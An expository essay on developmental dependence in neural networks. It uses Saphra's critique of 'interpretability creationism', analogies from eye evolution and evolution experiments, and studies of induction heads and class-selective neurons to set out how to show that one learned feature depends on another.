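# Developmental Dependence in Neural Networks: How Features Learned Early Enable Later Ones

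## The claim and the vocabulary it needs

Neural networks acquire their abilities in stages. Early in training, a language model predicts text largely from which words tend to follow which, and only later shows signs of grammar. Developmental dependence is a stronger relation than order alone. It holds when a network could not learn one thing, or would learn it much more slowly, without first learning another. The order of learning then shapes the finished network, and someone who examines only the finished network may misjudge what its parts are for.

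Naomi Saphra, a researcher now at Boston University who studies how language models change during training, made this case in her short essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She wrote it for people in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and assumed they knew the field's vocabulary. The sentence "Either Socrates is mortal or not" is enough to explain most of that vocabulary. Saphra and Lopez (2020) used it in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* to ask when a network has learned that "either" requires a later "or".

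### Training

Suppose a network reads the sentence word by word and guesses each next word. After "mortal", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The *loss* measures how bad the guess was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next word. If that word is "or", the loss is about 2.3 when the network gave it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when the probability was 0.9.

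What the network guesses depends on its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, which start out random. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that changes them. For each weight, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Then it moves all the weights a small step downhill:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

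Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) is the list of slopes, and $\eta$ is the step size. In practice the program estimates the slopes from a small random batch of text at each step, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

The slopes are correct only for the current weights. A connection that carries information about "either" forward through the sentence doesn't reduce the loss unless another part of the network can use that information to raise the probability of "or". So what a network can learn next depends on what it already contains. That is enough reason to look for dependence, but it doesn't prove that any particular case of it exists.

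A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment in training. By running the same test on a series of checkpoints, a researcher can see when the network begins to pass. Such a test measures a *capability*, something the network can do that shows in its outputs. In the example, the capability is predicting "or" after "mortal" when the sentence opened with "either", and not otherwise.

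### Looking inside

To do this, the network has to represent that an "either" is still open. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For each word, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property.

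*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that Saphra co-authored, uses a stricter definition. It says a feature must also be causally relevant to the concept it represents, so that changing the feature changes the related behaviour. This is a sensible rule for finished networks, but it is awkward for describing how they develop, because a feature may matter in the first hour of training and affect nothing by the last. The looser definition is more useful here because it still counts that as a feature.

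A *probe*, a common tool for finding features, is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, in this case to tell from the activations at "mortal" whether the sentence began with "either". If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Most current language models are *transformers*, and the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another are its *attention heads*. For the word at position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for every word $s$ that it can draw on, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that word's value in the result:

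$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{result}_t = \sum_s a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. After one more multiplication by learned weights, the head adds this result to the running representation of word $t$. A head that at "mortal" puts nearly all its weight on "Either" would make the opening word available exactly where the network needs it, and later components could then raise the probability of "or". The head and those later components would form a *circuit*: a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

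*Ablation* is the standard way to test such an explanation. A researcher removes or neutralises a component of the trained network, often by setting its output to zero, and measures what gets worse. If the probability of "or" drops sharply without the head, the finished network relies on the head. Ablation doesn't show how the network learned the skill. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene during training, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the head from forming. This is a *training-time intervention*, and it takes more compute than an ablation because it means training another network.

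### Saphra's charge and her four relations

Saphra's essay uses "creationists" for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. A trained network contains many patterns, and people easily invent purposes for them. Saphra compares these explanations to the story of how the leopard got his spots. She suspects that people have invented such purposes for attention patterns that happen to line up with grammar and for single neurons that respond selectively to one kind of input.

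Researchers also test their explanations with ablations, but Saphra raises two objections to relying on them. Interventions on a finished network usually change a few units slightly and can miss how features interact. They also put the network into states it never encountered in training, which may itself cause any erratic behaviour that follows. She repeated the concern in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. If shutting off one neuron makes a model bad at French, the reason may only be that the neuron interacts strongly with everything else. These objections are fair, but studying checkpoints alone doesn't resolve them, because checkpoints provide only observational evidence.

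History does help in ruling out a rival account, and Saphra gives an example from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results fell into clusters, each with its own way of generalising to new inputs. They suspected that some training runs became trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might simply have been slower and still on their way to the better one. It was impossible to tell which from the finished models alone. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models crossed over to the better cluster.

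From evolutionary biology Saphra takes four relations that could explain why a structure is present in a trained network:

- *Vestige*: the structure once had a function and has lost it, like the human tailbone.
- *Dependence*: the structure relies on something that was there earlier in training, like "the requirement for light sensing before a complex eye can develop".
- *Competition*: one property develops at another's expense, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses acuity.
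- *Side effect*: the structure is a by-product of the process, as Saphra takes junk DNA to be.

Competition was added later. The version of *Interpretability Creationism* on Saphra's own site has only the other three. The bibliography of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) dates her original post to June 2022.

Researchers cannot distinguish a vestige from a side effect by ablating the finished network, because removing either one changes nothing. The two differ only in the role they played earlier in training. Suppressing an early feature during training should hinder a later feature that depends on it and help one that competes with it.

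### Two experiments behind the analogy

The essay mentions dependence in one sentence and reports no experiment on it. It comes closest to evidence when it discusses grammar. In many language models, words that are close together in a sentence's syntax tree also have similar representations. Saphra suggests this could be simply because grammatical neighbours like "football match" often occur together, so it doesn't establish that the models process language hierarchically. She is more confident that some models do because they learn local relations first, and learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases.

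Saphra and Lopez tested this in the either/or experiment. They generated a million symbols of random text from a vocabulary of a thousand, and inserted a thousand instances of a rule: an opening symbol (the "either"), a filler of fixed length, and a closing symbol (the "or"). In one version, the fillers came from a list of 100 phrases, each of which also appeared a thousand times elsewhere in the text, so that the network could memorise them independently. In the other version, the fillers appeared only within the rule. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and has no attention heads.

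The network trained with familiar fillers learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but it failed when given random new fillers. The network trained with unfamiliar fillers could still predict the closing symbol, almost entirely from the opening symbol. Saphra and Lopez admit that the difference in speed has a second possible explanation. Unfamiliar fillers produce large errors of their own, which can swamp the part of the gradient that would teach the rule. They therefore rely on a measure of how far the network's representation of the opening symbol and the filler together differs from the sum of the two separately. That interaction was much stronger with familiar fillers and grew during training, as one would expect if the network was building the rule on top of the phrase. This is decent evidence for the weaker sort of dependence, in which the early feature speeds up the later one.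 It is not evidence that the rule required familiar phrases, since the other network learned a more general form of it without them.

Saphra's favourite example of a vestige is the class-selective neuron, a neuron in an image classifier that activates strongly for one class, such as cats, and weakly for the rest. Preventing these neurons from developing during training improves performance, she told Quanta Magazine, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs.

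That is true of some experiments but leaves out the most interesting one. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed selectivity through the training of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They scored each neuron by

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

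where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means that the neuron responds to a single class. In the early and middle layers the score shot up during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell again over the next few.

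Ranadive and colleagues then intervened during training by adding twenty times the average selectivity of those layers to the loss, so that gradient descent would reduce selectivity. When they applied this penalty from the start, accuracy suffered for as long as the penalty stayed on. When they waited until after the first epoch, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. Networks that had the penalty for only the first few epochs recovered, but took more than twenty further epochs to do so.

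So the same structure can help a network learn and later become a vestige, as selective neurons do. Ranadive and colleagues do not know how these neurons help. Strongly *encouraging* selectivity in the first epochs also hurt, which they take as a sign that the network naturally develops about the right amount. It could also mean that part of the damage comes from disturbing early training in any way.

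### How far Saphra takes it

Saphra limits the essay's argument in two ways. First, causal claims need interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to evolve naturally, and Saphra grants that existing claims about training may need to be tested by intervention too. Second, some questions can be answered from a finished network, without its training history, such as whether a neuron activates in the presence of some property or whether some information is still accessible. Even ancient people, she writes, could see that eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke, but it also shows that the obvious purpose can be wrong.

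She recommends running any analysis of the last checkpoint on several earlier ones too, which she says involves very little overhead. That is right for models with public checkpoints, but she told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that it is rarer still to see more than one training run of a large model.

Since then she has said that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way, because the answer bears on what the model will do in future. According to the abstract of her talk at UC Davis' *Linguistics/Statistics Seminar*, inspecting trained models cannot answer the "why" on its own. In *Position*, a paper she co-wrote, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call models "snapshots of time-evolving processes". The description of a podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *Training Is Nothing Like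 Learning* (2026), credits her with the view that many of the structures researchers find in trained models are vestigial. The essay claimed only that they may be. Both the interview and the position paper use selective neurons as the worked example, and one good case is not enough to show that many structures are vestigial.

She also told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together, and she described a language model in which an internal structure formed just before a jump in grammatical ability. That timing suggests a connection, but one feature can also form before another without helping it form. A network will usually learn short phrases before it learns the either/or construction, if only because short phrases are more common and their patterns more regular, and it would do so even if the phrases contributed nothing to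 learning the construction. When is the order in which two features form evidence that the later one needed the earlier one, and how does the answer change the way someone interprets the final model?

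## What the evolution of eyes shows and how far it carries over

Saphra's comparison draws only on the point that animals had to sense light before they could evolve complicated eyes. Biologists have proposed a longer sequence of stages in the evolution of the eye, with physical reasons for the order. They have also tested experimentally whether two other traits, one in self-copying computer programs and one in bacteria, depended on something that evolved earlier.

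### From a patch of cells to a lens

The simplest light organ is a flat patch of light-sensitive cells. It detects how bright the surroundings are but not where the light comes from. Brightness alone is useful because it varies with the time of day and with depth in water, and *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) argues that animals first used light in this way. Adding dark pigment on one side of the cells makes them sensitive to direction. An animal that turns its body can then compare one side with the other and swim towards the light or away from it. The pigment probably didn't evolve for this purpose, since exposed cells already contained it as protection against radiation damage.

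If the patch has several receptor cells and sinks into a cup, the rim shades each cell from a different side. The animal can then compare directions without moving, which gives it a crude image. Narrowing the mouth of the cup to a pinhole sharpens the image, because each cell receives light from a smaller angle, but also makes it dimmer. A lens can form an image that is both sharp and bright, because it collects light across its whole width and focuses it.

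Each change would do little without the ones before it. A rim has nothing to shade if no cell responds to light. A pinhole over a single cell mainly reduces the light that reaches it, and a lens needs a layer of cells behind it to receive the image.

Another stage, the folding and stacking of cell membranes, doesn't show in the outline of the eye. The pigment that detects light sits in the cell's membrane, and one double layer of membrane absorbs at most 0.1 per cent of the light. Nilsson calculated that this is enough for a cell that only monitors overall brightness, even by moonlight. A cell that contributes to an image must absorb more, because narrowing its view from 180 degrees to the 25 degrees of a small cup eye cuts the rate at which it catches photons by a factor of 42, and it must also respond faster or movement will blur the image. Even daylight is too dim for such an eye unless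 its cells fold and stack their membranes. A human rod cell has about 1,300 stacked discs.

Stacking makes a cell 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive, which is enough to bring the angle down to about 10 degrees at best. An animal needs a lens to see more sharply than that. A lens can be millimetres or even centimetres across, so it collects much more light than an animal cell, which is only 5 to 10 micrometres across.

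Nilsson infers the sequence from living animals and physics, and assumes that less demanding uses of light came first. Nilsson's later paper, *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, argues that vision evolved many times independently and that its uses appeared in the same general order each time, with few exceptions. A repeated order is better evidence of dependence than a single case, but easier uses might come first every time without helping the harder ones evolve. The photon calculations are more convincing because they give a reason why a cup eye without stacked membranes would fail.

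A later stage can also replace an earlier one or exist alongside it. When eyes could take in a whole scene all at once, animals probably stopped scanning by moving their bodies. Monitoring the daily cycle of light remained useful, so Nilsson expects that the cells responsible for it were duplicated and one copy evolved to sense direction.

### How long the eye would take

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how many generations it would take for a light-sensitive patch to evolve into an eye with a lens. In their model, the patch starts as a transparent protective layer, a layer of receptor cells and a layer of dark pigment. It then sinks into a cup, the opening narrows and a lens forms. Every small change along the way increases the spatial information that the eye can detect.

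They measured the path in steps of 1 per cent, each of which changed a length, a width or a protein density by that much, and counted 1,829 steps. Multiplied together, these amount to a change by a factor of about 80 million. They assumed that selection could shift a trait by only 0.005 per cent per generation, so the number of generations $n$ satisfies

$$1.00005^{\,n} = 1.01^{1829} \approx 8.0 \times 10^{7}, \qquad n \approx 364{,}000.$$

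At one generation a year, that is a few hundred thousand years. The estimate is "pessimistic" because Nilsson and Pelger assumed weak selection and little variation for it to act on, and let only one trait change at a time.

Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, as Gregory (2008) points out in *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, though people often call it a simulation. No mutations occur in it and no animals compete. It shows that a path exists on which every step is an improvement, and that evolution could follow this path in a geologically short time. It doesn't show that the steps had to come in this order, because Nilsson and Pelger didn't try others. The model starts with the receptor cells already in place, so it assumes the step that Saphra's analogy is about. It also leaves out the nervous system needed to use the image.

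### A controlled test with digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, could change the conditions and start again, which nobody can do with eyes. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, make random copying errors and compete for energy in the form of processing time. The first program was 50 instructions long and could do nothing except copy itself. Programs earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree:

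$$\text{EQU}(A,B) = (A \wedge B) \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

The programs had only one logic instruction, *nand* ("not and"), and EQU takes at least five *nand* instructions, properly coordinated with other instructions. Performing a function that takes at least $n$ *nand* instructions multiplied a program's energy by $2^n$, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions increased a program's energy.

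| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn energy only from EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They lacked selection to preserve the simpler functions. But no particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues withheld rewards in 36 different combinations, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved at least once under every combination.

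The intervention removed the rewards for the simpler functions, but programs could still evolve those functions by chance. It therefore tests whether selection on the simpler functions is necessary more directly than whether the functions themselves are. Zero successes in fifty is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful, and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a good answer for biology, but anyone who applies the result elsewhere has to check that the intermediates are useful there too.

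For one population, the researchers traced the whole line of descent. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU had knocked out NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had the resulting genotype. To test whether EQU depended on this mutation or the lineage had merely survived it, Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, and EQU disappeared. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before it, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

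The mutation that produced EQU in the traced population also destroyed another simple function, AND. By the end of the run, the lineage had regained both NAND and AND. Testing the final program would therefore reveal all nine functions, but not that three of them, including NAND and AND, were missing when EQU first appeared.

### Potentiation in bacteria

EQU appeared in a single step after a long preparation, and an experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* separates the two more clearly. Richard Lenski began it in 1988 with twelve populations from one ancestor. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in a medium that also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take into its cells when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later.

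Just before generation 31,500, one population produced cells that could grow weakly on citrate. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski investigated why this had taken so long. The trait might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that made a later one possible.

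Blount and colleagues tested this by reviving frozen cells from different generations and letting them evolve again. If the trait depended only on a rare mutation, early and late cells should have had the same chance of evolving it. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the trait significantly more often. The researchers concluded that a *potentiating* change, one that makes a trait more likely without producing it, had occurred by generation 20,000.

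The change that made the trait visible came more than 10,000 generations later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found it by sequencing the genomes of 29 clones. A duplicated stretch of DNA had placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. Extra copies of this arrangement later strengthened the trait. Blount also found that three separate branches of the population could evolve citrate use, some more readily than others, so the potentiation probably involved several mutations, which a record of only when the bacteria began to grow on citrate would have missed.

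Some biologists dispute how much history the trait needs. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the usual reading of the experiment, and their group had earlier obtained citrate users within 100 generations by selecting for them directly. This result counts against any claim that citrate use always needs thousands of generations of preparation. It doesn't account for the difference between early and late clones in the replays, so the dependence seems to be real but specific to the conditions of Lenski's experiment.

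Biologists call this kind of dependence on history *contingency*. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* explains that the word can also refer to an unlikely, unpredictable event. Citrate use seems to have been contingent in both senses. The stages of the eye also depend on one another, but if Nilsson is right, they have followed a fairly predictable order in many animal groups.

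### Comparing evolution with gradient descent

Saphra grants in The Gradient that stochastic gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution". The comparison works best for how both processes build on what already exists. Both make small changes, and neither can select a change for a benefit that would appear only many steps later. Both also reuse parts. The light-detecting proteins in animal eyes belong to a family whose members mostly detect chemicals, and the network in Saphra and Lopez's experiment seems to have built its rule on phrases it had already memorised.

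Dependence also requires the same kind of interaction in both. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* notes that if the effects of mutations on fitness are completely independent, later mutations can't depend causally on earlier ones. The equivalent for a network is a loss that splits into two separate parts:

$$L(w_A, w_B) = L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)$$

The gradient for the weights $w_B$ is then $\nabla L_B(w_B)$. It doesn't depend on $w_A$, so gradient descent would build feature B the same way whether or not feature A formed. A can help B only if the two interact in the loss, but an interaction might also make A hinder B.

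Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how they find improvements. Mutations are random, and selection acts on them afterwards. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, 103 of the 111 steps to EQU were single mutations. Gradient descent calculates a direction and can adjust every weight in the network at once, so it can improve several unfinished parts together as long as each has some effect on the loss. We therefore can't predict what a network will do from the failure of all fifty populations that were rewarded only for EQU. Gradient descent has similar difficulty only where the slope towards a complex feature is close to zero until a simpler one exists.

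Harmful stepping stones carry over badly. For a small step size $\eta$,

$$L(w - \eta \nabla L) \approx L(w) - \eta \, \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2,$$

and the last term can't increase the loss. Real training steps are larger than this approximation allows and use gradients from small batches, so the loss does sometimes rise. But a network has no equivalent of two damaged individuals surviving in a population of 3,600 while the rest carry on as before. Trade-offs carry over better. The loss is an average over many predictions, so a network can get worse at one thing while its loss falls. Similarly, 20 of the 23 mutations that produced EQU cost the program at least one simpler function.

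A population can also preserve lineages that are less fit now but have more potential to improve, which a single network can't do. Woods, Barrick and colleagues, in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived four clones from Lenski's experiment. The two whose descendants would eventually take over were less fit at that point than the two whose lineages would die out. When the researchers replayed evolution many times, the eventual winners overtook the others because they had more room to improve. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, likewise connect the evolution of citrate use to competition inside the population. Ordinary training has one network and no rival lineages. It doesn't reward a feature for preparing the way for another, so the feature has to reduce the loss itself or arise as a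 by-product of something that does.

A network has no offspring either, but its weights persist from one step to the next until an update changes them, which is enough inheritance for early features to support later ones. The most useful lesson from the bacteria, that a potentiating change can come well before the visible trait, therefore doesn't depend on having a population. A network could acquire what it needs for a capability long before it passes any test of that capability.

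Researchers could look for such a gap with a replay experiment, using checkpoints as the frozen samples. They would restart training many times from each checkpoint, shuffle the remaining data differently each time, and count how often the capability appeared within a fixed number of steps. A jump in the success rate between two checkpoints would show roughly when the network became ready to learn it. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) describes another design that would transfer easily, in which populations first have different histories and then evolve under the same conditions.

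But a replay wouldn't identify the feature responsible. The later checkpoint might have acquired a separate prerequisite, or a stronger form of the capability itself that was still too weak for the test to detect. To tell these apart, researchers would have to suppress the suspected prerequisite and train again. Even that could mislead them, because a network that has lost its usual route to a feature may find another. Similarly, EQU still evolved without rewards for one or two of the simpler functions.

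## What it means for one feature to depend on another

One feature or capability, B, depends developmentally on another, A, if preventing A during training would have prevented or delayed B. This is a claim about a training run that usually never took place, so observing the actual run is not enough to settle it.

Measuring it takes a test for B and a threshold that counts as passing. B's *emergence time*, $T_B$, is the first checkpoint at which the network passes. $T_B(A\text{ blocked})$ is its emergence time in another run that differs only in that something keeps A from forming. If training stops at $T_{\max}$, B can depend on A in two ways:

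$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{strict:}\quad & T_B \le T_{\max} < T_B(A\text{ blocked})\\
\text{facilitating:}\quad & T_B < T_B(A\text{ blocked}) \le T_{\max}
\end{aligned}
$$

B depends *strictly* on A if B never appears without A in the training considered. The dependence is *facilitating* if B still appears without A, but later or in a weaker form. Emergence times alone don't reveal a B that appears on time but stays weaker than it would have been with A. If B appears sooner when A is blocked, the two features compete. Emergence times also vary between runs that differ only in their random starting weights, so a fair comparison needs several runs with A blocked and several with A allowed to form.

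Suppose a network learns by step 10,000 that "either" requires "or", but takes until step 25,000 if a researcher keeps it from learning the short phrases in between. The dependence is facilitating if training runs for 100,000 steps, but it would count as strict if training stopped at step 20,000, before the delayed network had learned the rule. A real case is the slow recovery from an early penalty on class-selective neurons. Ranadive and colleagues trained for 90 epochs, and a much shorter run would have made the delay look permanent.

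Architecture can create a dependence or remove it. Many transformers learn *induction heads*, which are attention heads that copy. If the current word has appeared before, an induction head finds the word that followed it and predicts that word again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers of attention because a word's representation initially contains nothing about the word before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information before an induction head can search for it. The transformers in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a ready-made copying head, so they can copy without learning either step.

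The data matter too. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers to label an image by finding its match among two labelled images. Adding classes of image slowed learning of the matching, while adding possible labels slowed learning to copy the label, and either change delayed the whole ability. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, could matter as well. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, allow that abrupt jumps in ability might vanish under better settings. The claim that B needs A is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the network, the data, the optimiser and the length of training.

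### Order without dependence

A network can learn feature A before feature B even if A does not help it learn B. For example, some linear networks learn unrelated patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest.

In language models, an obvious common cause is how often patterns occur in the training text, as with short phrases and the either/or construction. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theory by Eric Michaud and co-authors in which skills differ in frequency and networks learn them in the order that best reduces the loss. The theory predicts an order even though it treats the skills as independent.

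Researchers can also build an order into their tests, as Liu and colleagues did by constructing composite tasks from simple ones. In one, the model must put a verb into its "-ing" form and capitalise it, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". In 54 of the 76 cases they checked, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. They note that the dependence between tasks is part of their design, not a claim about what happens inside the model.

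Scoring alone could make a composite appear to emerge after its components. If a network gets the "-ing" form right 85 per cent of the time and the capitals right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right only $0.85 \times 0.90 = 76.5$ per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, both components would count as having emerged but the composite wouldn't, even though the network already combines them perfectly. The exceptions are more informative. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three cases before both. In those cases the network didn't need to pass the component's test first, although it may have had some weaker form of the component that the test missed.

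### When the test for B measures A

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves, and they proposed that the heads were responsible for much of it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), using tasks whose answers a model can't copy from the prompt. For instance, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" has to produce "Cairo".

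They trained two models with a billion weights each. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token (a word or piece of a word) that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens, so forming induction heads would reduce the loss much less. On repeated sequences of random tokens, this model's accuracy was 66 per cent below the ordinary model's. Yet it began to solve tasks of the "Cairo" kind at about the same point in training, and by the end it averaged 19.5 per cent on 34 of them, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model.

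Much of the apparent link comes from the old measure of in-context learning, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Because text repeats itself so often, this mostly measures copying. When Şahin and colleagues used only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump.

Changing the test can also reverse the conclusion about whether one feature depends on another. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model averaged 39.2 per cent and the model with weakened copying averaged 9.4 per cent. When the researchers chose examples whose answers never matched the correct one, the ordinary model averaged 4.7 per cent and the model with weakened copying 18.1 per cent. So a good score on the original test depended on copying, probably because the examples often contained the correct answer.

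All this makes it unlikely that the "Cairo" tasks strictly depend on strong copying. A small delay is harder to rule out. The intervention didn't remove copying completely, and the main comparison uses one run of each model, although two further pairs of runs showed similar trends.

### Needing a part to learn and needing it to run

B depends on A *at run time* if removing A from the finished network breaks B. This is what an ablation tests. Developmental and run-time dependence can occur together or separately:

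| | Removing A from the finished network breaks B | Removing A from the finished network does little to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking A in training prevents or delays B** | A: information about the previous word. B: copying by induction heads | A: class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers. B: accurate image classification |
| **Blocking A in training doesn't delay B** | A: one of two interchangeable heads. B: predicting "or" (constructed example) | A: strong copying. B: tasks of the "Cairo" kind (provisional) |

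Induction heads need information about the previous word both to form and to work. In a small network with no other use for that information, supplying it doesn't reduce the loss until an induction head can use it. The part that supplies it therefore depends on the induction head too. In this *mutual dependence*, blocking either part holds back the other, so it makes little sense to ask which came first.

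Selective neurons in a network's early and middle layers are a *transient prerequisite*, meaning that the network needs them to learn something but no longer needs them once it has learned it. Ranadive and colleagues found that in trained networks, switching off the most selective neurons in these layers first did less damage than choosing neurons at random. Switching off the selective neurons did more damage early in training. In the last group of layers, selective neurons mattered more than random ones throughout training, so the example doesn't apply there.

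In the constructed example, two attention heads could each carry information about "either" forward to "mortal". The network happens to use one of them, and later components come to rely on it. Removing this head from the finished network ruins the prediction of "or". If a researcher had blocked it from the start, the network would have learned to use the other head just as quickly.

Singh and colleagues found something similar in small transformers. They trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, trying each head in turn. Every network learned the task, but later than the network with all eight heads active, so the extra heads helped with learning even though they weren't necessary. Ablating heads in the full network after training revealed little of this, because the remaining heads compensated. Removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent,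 and removing any other had almost no effect. An ablation can therefore miss a part that contributes, just as it can pick out a part that the network could have replaced during training.

The "Cairo" entry is provisional because it combines evidence about training with evidence about run time. The training experiment suggests that weakening copying causes no large delay. For run time, Şahin and colleagues cite earlier work that found that other attention heads matter more than induction heads for in-context tasks.

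### How strong different kinds of evidence are

The order in which two features appear in a single training run is the weakest evidence that one depends on the other. Chance, the features' frequency in the data, the difficulty of the tests or the choice of threshold can also produce that order.

An order that appears across many seeds and models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other explanations remain. Liu and colleagues compared 45 pairs of models by the order in which they reached 80 per cent accuracy on different tasks, and found rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). These models learned from large bodies of text that probably share many patterns, and they all took the same tests. The agreement also fell considerably when the researchers set each threshold as a fraction of the model's own best score.

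Predicting when B will appear is a harder test, but the prediction has to be based on A. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from those of other tasks that the model represented similarly, and accounted for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the composites' curves resembled one another in ways that the simple tasks' curves didn't capture. Similar difficulty could explain this at least as well as dependence on the components. A stronger test would be to predict that B appears later when something delays A, though whatever delayed A might also delay B directly.

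Suppressing A comes closest to the definition, since it produces the run in which A is blocked. If B then fails to appear, the main rival explanation is that the intervention damaged something else. Şahin and colleagues checked for this by training a third model with the same number of tokens left out, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7, while the model with targeted omissions reached only 13.3. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens were left out, not how many.

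Some suppression experiments lack such a clean control. Ranadive and colleagues found that pushing selectivity up or down made the network favour some classes over others in the first few epochs. These lopsided predictions, rather than the missing selective neurons, could explain part of the slow learning. The effect of timing also depends on the penalty's strength. When the penalty was a twentieth as strong as in the main experiment, starting it after five epochs instead of at the beginning made little difference. Chen and colleagues, who suppressed attention between grammatically related words and found that grammar suffered, acknowledge that they may have affected something closely associated with that attention.

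Suppressing A may also leave B unharmed even though B normally depends on A. The researcher may not have removed enough of A, or another component may have taken over its function. It helps to measure A throughout the run and look for substitutes before concluding that B didn't depend on A.

If blocking A delays B and supplying A early makes B appear sooner, general damage to the network is a poor explanation for both results, because a clumsy intervention can easily slow learning but is much less likely to speed it up. Early supply alone doesn't show that B needs A, though, because the network might otherwise have learned B by a different route.

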